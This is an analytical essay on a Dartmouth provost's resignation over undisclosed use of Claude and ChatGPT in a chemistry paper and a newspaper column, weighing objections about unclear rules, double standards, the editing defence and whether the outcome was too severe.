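Scholars quoted in The College Fix's *Provost resigned after probe over AI use* (2026) objected that Dartmouth lacked clear rules. "Who can hang a man in the wild, wild west," one asked, adding that the phrase accurately described AI in higher education. The worry is about fair notice, since it seems unfair to condemn people for not doing what their institution never told them it expected.

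A good deal of evidence supports the objection. Kotz's 2023 announcement dealt with the classroom and set no rule for professors' own writing. The AI plan Schnell inherited (Dartmouth, 2025) listed four priorities, including "AI ambassadors" to help faculty use AI in research, but none was a disclosure rule for faculty.

The university's communications staff were also working on AI informally. In May 2026 The Dartmouth (2026) asked about an "institutional AI Learning and Development Committee" that a former employee had listed on LinkedIn. It was told that the committee was not a "formal institutional body", and that the Office of Communications had a "voluntary internal working group" on AI. In the message announcing Schnell's resignation, as Dartmouth published it, Beilock wrote of a time when "we establish shared AI norms". The university was still establishing these norms, so they are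 a weak basis for judging what someone did months earlier.

Dartmouth had given its faculty some guidance. The information technology office's guidelines of May 2026 asked people to note when AI "materially contributes" to research, code or written work. Claude's corrections to the chemistry paper, which came out four months later, seem to qualify. Because the guidelines came from a technical office, a professor might not have read them or might have taken them as advice. It's harder to excuse Schnell, because the provost's office oversees institutional policies and he was one of the few people with the power to clarify Dartmouth's expectations if they were unclear.

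The main reply to the objection is that the case against him doesn't depend on a Dartmouth AI rule. The journal and the Post each had its own rule, and he broke both. Academics have to follow each publisher's instructions on word limits, conflicts of interest and references, whether or not their university repeats them. Schnell also didn't need a Dartmouth policy to know that he should answer the president accurately.

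This reply answers the objection to the committee's findings about the two publications and his candour, but it works less well for the finding about Dartmouth's standards. Suppose Schnell had published a heavily AI-edited essay on a website with no AI policy, told nobody, and answered truthfully when someone asked. He would have broken no publisher's rule and concealed nothing from an investigator. The only complaint left would be that undisclosed AI editing is dishonest in itself, and academics disagree about that. Dartmouth could not fairly have ruled against him on that question afterwards by appealing to a general principle of integrity.

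The committee avoided that difficulty by concentrating on writings whose publishers had AI rules. He failed to meet those rules, and it is much easier to argue that a scholar fell short of "honesty" in "scholarship" when the journal had spelled out what he needed to disclose. The finding under Dartmouth's policies is therefore reasonable, but it largely follows from the other findings. It adds no separate evidence against him, and it shouldn't serve as a precedent for treating all undisclosed AI editing by Dartmouth's faculty as a breach of integrity.

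### The charge of a double standard

Students complained that they have to acknowledge generative AI when they use it in coursework, but the provost had not acknowledged it in his publications. Palmer reported that students and faculty accused Schnell of violating the honour code.

Taken literally, the accusation fails because the requirement to acknowledge AI applies to coursework, and Schnell was not taking a course. It also makes sense to be stricter with students about *using* AI, because a student's essay is evidence of what the student has learned, and it is much weaker evidence if ChatGPT wrote it. A chemistry paper is supposed to give other chemists true information about reactions, and it can do that even if an AI improved every sentence.

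That difference doesn't justify a weaker rule on *disclosure*. Unlike the writer, a teacher or journal editor doesn't know how AI was used. The teacher needs that information to judge the student, and the editor needs it to decide whether the use was acceptable and what to check.

The two sets of rules also have a similar structure. Kotz had let each instructor set the limits on AI in coursework, so a student might be forbidden to use it in one course and encouraged to in the next. Academics face similar differences because each publisher sets its own rules. The chemistry journal allowed AI with an acknowledgement, and the Post forbade it. If a student ignored their instructors' rules, Dartmouth probably wouldn't accept the lack of a single clear college-wide rule on AI as an excuse.

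This makes the double-standard argument stronger as a criticism of Schnell than of Dartmouth's written policies. The policies call for honesty from both groups and leave the details to whoever receives the work. People were angry that the provost hadn't done what students have to do every term.

It was also a practical problem, because the student rule relies heavily on trust. In 2023 Scott Pauls, who directed Dartmouth's centre for teaching, told The Dartmouth that generative AI was difficult to detect in academic work unless the violation was "egregious". If instructors usually can't catch students who don't disclose their AI use, the rule depends on voluntary disclosure, and students have less reason to disclose when the university's chief academic officer has kept quiet about his own use.

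The procedures differed, but not only in Schnell's favour. An undergraduate accused of breaking the honour principle can face a formal finding, whereas Schnell faced an advisory committee that could not make one or compel him to hand over his logs. But Dartmouth published the committee's conclusions about him, along with his name and his requests to Claude.

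## 28 October onwards: the resignation and the objections

### The resignation

The committee reported on a Tuesday, and Schnell's resignation became public the next day. In a message Dartmouth published on 28 October, President Beilock linked to the full report and quoted its main conclusions. She wrote that Schnell had resigned as provost "out of respect for his colleagues and the institution" and was leaving the university. She added, "This was his decision," and thanked him for his leadership.

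Schnell had been about to face a vote of no confidence, which Palmer reported faculty leaders were due to hold less than two weeks later. Such votes are usually symbolic, because the president or the trustees decide whether an administrator stays. But a provost gets most things done through deans and professors, and will struggle to do the job after losing one. Palmer mentioned the vote on the day the report came out, so faculty leaders had probably scheduled it before they could read the committee's findings, which were unlikely to have improved his chances.

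Beilock's statement that the decision was his may be accurate but incomplete. People often resign because they expect to be dismissed or to lose a vote. There is no public evidence that she asked him to leave or that she would have kept him. Her message gave no terms for his departure, so outsiders can't tell whether he negotiated any.

Schnell left Dartmouth altogether, which is more surprising. Provosts who step down often go back to research and teaching, as his predecessor, David Kotz, had planned to do.

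Matthew Delmont, a historian of the civil rights movement and an associate dean, became interim provost for 20 months, through June 2028. In *A Q&A With Interim Provost Matthew Delmont* (2026), which Dartmouth published on 6 November, he said his first job was "to provide stability". He also wanted to improve internal communications, which had been a source of complaint in the dispute over the Anthropic partnership.

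### What Schnell and Dartmouth have said since

Schnell has said almost nothing in public. When the Associated Press approached him for the story that ABC News carried on 29 October, he referred its questions to his attorneys, who did not immediately respond. Neither Schnell nor his attorneys appear to have published a reply to the report by early December. Senior executives often use attorneys to negotiate an exit, so hiring them doesn't mean that he plans to sue.

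His defenders have therefore had to use statements he made before the committee reported. Anne Hendershott's article of 30 November in Crisis Magazine, the fullest defence of him, relies on "his own account" that he used AI mainly to improve clarity and streamline his writing. He had told the student newspaper much the same in September, before anyone outside Dartmouth knew what was in the Claude logs.

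Beilock announced no new AI rule with the resignation. She wrote that Dartmouth was still establishing shared norms, and mentioned a discussion at the Hanover Inn earlier in October that nearly 400 people had attended. The day after her message, a conference opened to mark 70 years since the Dartmouth summer workshop on AI, titled "What Must Remain Human?" For guidance on what to disclose in a paper, professors still had the publisher's instructions and the information technology office's guidelines from May.

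### Headlines about a detector

Some headlines gave the impression that Schnell had lost his job because of an AI detector. Williams (2026) credited the faculty committee in the story's summary but did not mention it in the headline, *Dartmouth provost resigns after AI detector flags his writing*.

The committee based its findings on the Claude logs, Schnell's emails and his own statements, and did not use an AI detector. The headline does give the events in the correct order, since Pangram flagged the Post column in August and Schnell resigned in October.

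Semafor asked Schnell about the column because Pangram's detector had flagged it, and he answered that he had used ChatGPT. His answer could serve as evidence even for someone who thinks detectors are worthless.

The case is not evidence that Schnell lost his post to a false positive, or that a high detector score is enough to punish a student. The mistake could lead someone who distrusts detectors to believe the former, and an instructor to believe the latter, reasoning that a high score was apparently enough to bring down a provost.

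### Was the AI only an editor?

Hendershott mainly argues that there is "a big difference between outsourcing thought and refining expression", and that Schnell did only the second. People have always had help with their prose. She had just finished her ninth book, and her copy editor had fixed its grammar, removed clichés and caught "unclear arguments". If she had asked an AI for the same changes, she writes, something similar might have happened to her. She also points out that Schnell speaks and writes in five languages. A writer working in a second language benefits more from an editor than a native speaker does, and an LLM is much cheaper.

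She is right that the distinction matters. A scientist who has an idea, tests it and gets help describing it has done the science. Critics miss this if they treat that scientist like someone who asked a chatbot for a paper and signed it.

The chemistry paper fits her description only in part. Her copy editor found wrong dates and percentages and "pointed them out to me so that I could correct them". Schnell asked Claude to correct the manuscript and the code, and then to list its changes. If he read it carefully, the list gave him something like her tracked changes. But repairing a program that may produce a paper's results and generating a figure are not ways of refining expression.

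Her comparison also leaves out that her publisher would normally know about the copy editor, and often hires one. Schnell's journal didn't know he had used Claude, and it had asked authors to report this kind of help. To face similar consequences, Hendershott would have had to use AI under a rule that required disclosure, fail to disclose it, and then give her employer and her publisher inaccurate or incomplete accounts of what she had done.

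The editor defence fails for a different reason with the Post column. The newspaper's rule against AI made no exception for editing, so Schnell broke it even if ChatGPT did only what a good copy editor does. It is fair to object that such a rule is hard on people who write in a second language, though the Post's own staff did give Schnell several rounds of editing.

It is also unclear whether ChatGPT was only an editor on the column. Schnell said it had helped to "refine a few arguments", which sounds closer to thought than to expression. Human editors do this too. Hendershott's editor caught the unclear arguments, so the line between thought and expression is blurry even in her example.

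Her claim that nothing in the public record suggests AI supplied his expertise, findings or judgement is too strong. In two of the five requests the committee quoted, Schnell asked Claude to judge the science of the chemistry paper, although the requests don't show how Claude answered or whether he relied on its answers. For the column, the lack of such evidence proves little because he did not hand over his personal logs.

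She also accuses his critics, Beilock among them, of looking at "the presence of AI rather than its function". The accusation is true of the Post's rule and of some of the anger on campus, but not of the committee, which listed what Claude had done to the text, the code and the figures. It also doesn't describe Beilock's message very well, since she asked leaders to show "transparency and human judgment" and wrote in the same paragraph about keeping Dartmouth at the forefront of AI.

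### Taking responsibility and claiming authorship

Schnell's second defence doesn't depend on how much the AI did. He told the student newspaper that he was "fully responsible for any text under my signature". If an author takes responsibility for every sentence, perhaps readers shouldn't care where it came from.

The Floating Continent answered this two weeks before the resignation. The blog compares Schnell with a software engineer, Indradhanush Gupta, who stopped listing Claude as a co-author of his code because he thought the credit gave people a way to "shirk responsibility for mistakes". It replies that people can take responsibility for something without claiming to have made it. Programmers who write in a language such as C use a program called a compiler to translate their code into instructions for the processor. They are responsible for the software if it fails, but they don't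 claim to have written the compiler's output.

Knowing which parts of a program a person wrote and which a machine generated also helps when the program misbehaves, because the mistakes are likely to be of different kinds. The blog cites a proposal by Carson Gross, a computer scientist at Montana State University, that engineers who use LLMs should save a written description of the software next to the code generated from it. Later readers could then compare what the human intended with what the model produced.

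This is a good argument against Schnell's handling of the chemistry paper. The paper already had a code repository, and he could have added a short note there listing Claude's changes. A chemist who got a strange result from the program would then have known which lines to check first, whereas Schnell's willingness to take the blame for an error wouldn't help the chemist find it.

The compiler comparison is weaker for prose. A compiler is supposed to preserve the meaning of what the programmer wrote, and usually does, but an LLM asked to improve a paragraph may change the claim in it, which makes disclosure more useful. But applied strictly, the comparison would also mean that Hendershott is not the author of a sentence her copy editor partly rewrote, and most people would say she is.

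Disclosing the use of AI would have told readers how Schnell wrote the Post column, but he still wouldn't have met the newspaper's condition that he use no AI at all. Taking responsibility for every word doesn't change that.

### Was he a scapegoat?

Hendershott's other charge is that Dartmouth promoted AI for years and then "made a scapegoat" of its provost for embracing it more enthusiastically than the institution was ready to. On this view, Schnell took the blame because people were anxious about AI.

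This view has some merit. Some of the students who attacked his column were also attacking the AI programme, and many faculty members had been unhappy about the Anthropic deal. His resignation dealt with the complaints about his own writing but did not address objections to the partnership or to how the university had decided on it. Dartmouth kept its programme and lost the official most closely associated with it, as one would expect if he were a scapegoat.

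But a scapegoat takes the blame for what other people did, and Schnell committed the two documented breaches himself. Nobody at Dartmouth told him to leave Claude out of his email to the journal. He had also helped promote AI there, so if the university was too enthusiastic about it, he shared the responsibility.

An institution can also promote AI and require people to disclose their use of it, just as a hospital can encourage its doctors to prescribe a new drug and still discipline one who keeps it off the patient's chart. The committee objected that Schnell had broken publishers' rules and had not been forthcoming. The irony Hendershott sees would be real if Dartmouth had urged its faculty to use Claude and then condemned Schnell for using it.

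The charge would be more convincing if other senior people at Dartmouth had done the same thing and kept their jobs. The survey Palmer cited shows that many chief academic officers use AI to draft messages, but drafting a staff email doesn't breach a journal's rules. The committee reviewed only Schnell, so its report can't show whether he was unusual.

### Was the result too severe?

The Claude logs or the missing ChatGPT logs could support or refute the claim that AI was only Schnell's editor. The scapegoat argument is mostly about severity and blame, and even if it is entirely right, he would still have broken both publishers' rules. The complaint that Dartmouth lacked clear rules for its faculty is relevant to whether the university judged him fairly by its own standards, but it does not change the fact that he broke the publishers' rules.

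Losing a job over the two breaches alone would be harsh for an ordinary professor. A journal can correct a missing disclosure by adding a note to the article, and a newspaper can do the same or stop accepting the writer's columns. The committee recommended no disciplinary action. Schnell had no formal hearing to contest its findings, though he had passed up the chance to meet the committee.

The case for his leaving the provost's office is much stronger, because it depends on his job as well as the breaches. The provost is responsible for academic integrity across the university, and students have to acknowledge any use of AI in their coursework. Beilock also had to rely on what he told her. In September he wrote to her that he had not used AI for substantive edits to the chemistry paper, and a month later the committee told her that he had used Claude to "substantially edit" it. Even if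 his mistake was honest, she would have had reason to check his next assurance about AI, and a president can't easily work with a chief academic officer on those terms.

The column was more embarrassing because it was about students cheating with AI, but Schnell admitted using ChatGPT on it as soon as Semafor asked. The paper attracted less ridicule but did more damage to his credibility, because his explanations to the president and the journal didn't match the logs.

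None of this explains why Schnell left Dartmouth altogether instead of only stepping down as provost. A professor with an uncorrected disclosure in one paper and a broken promise to a newspaper could normally expect to stay. Hendershott writes as though the university had "sacrificed" him, while Beilock described his departure as his own choice. The objection that Dartmouth punished him too severely is a serious one if he left to avoid dismissal, but it doesn't apply if he simply wanted to leave. Probably only he, Beilock and their lawyers know which it was.
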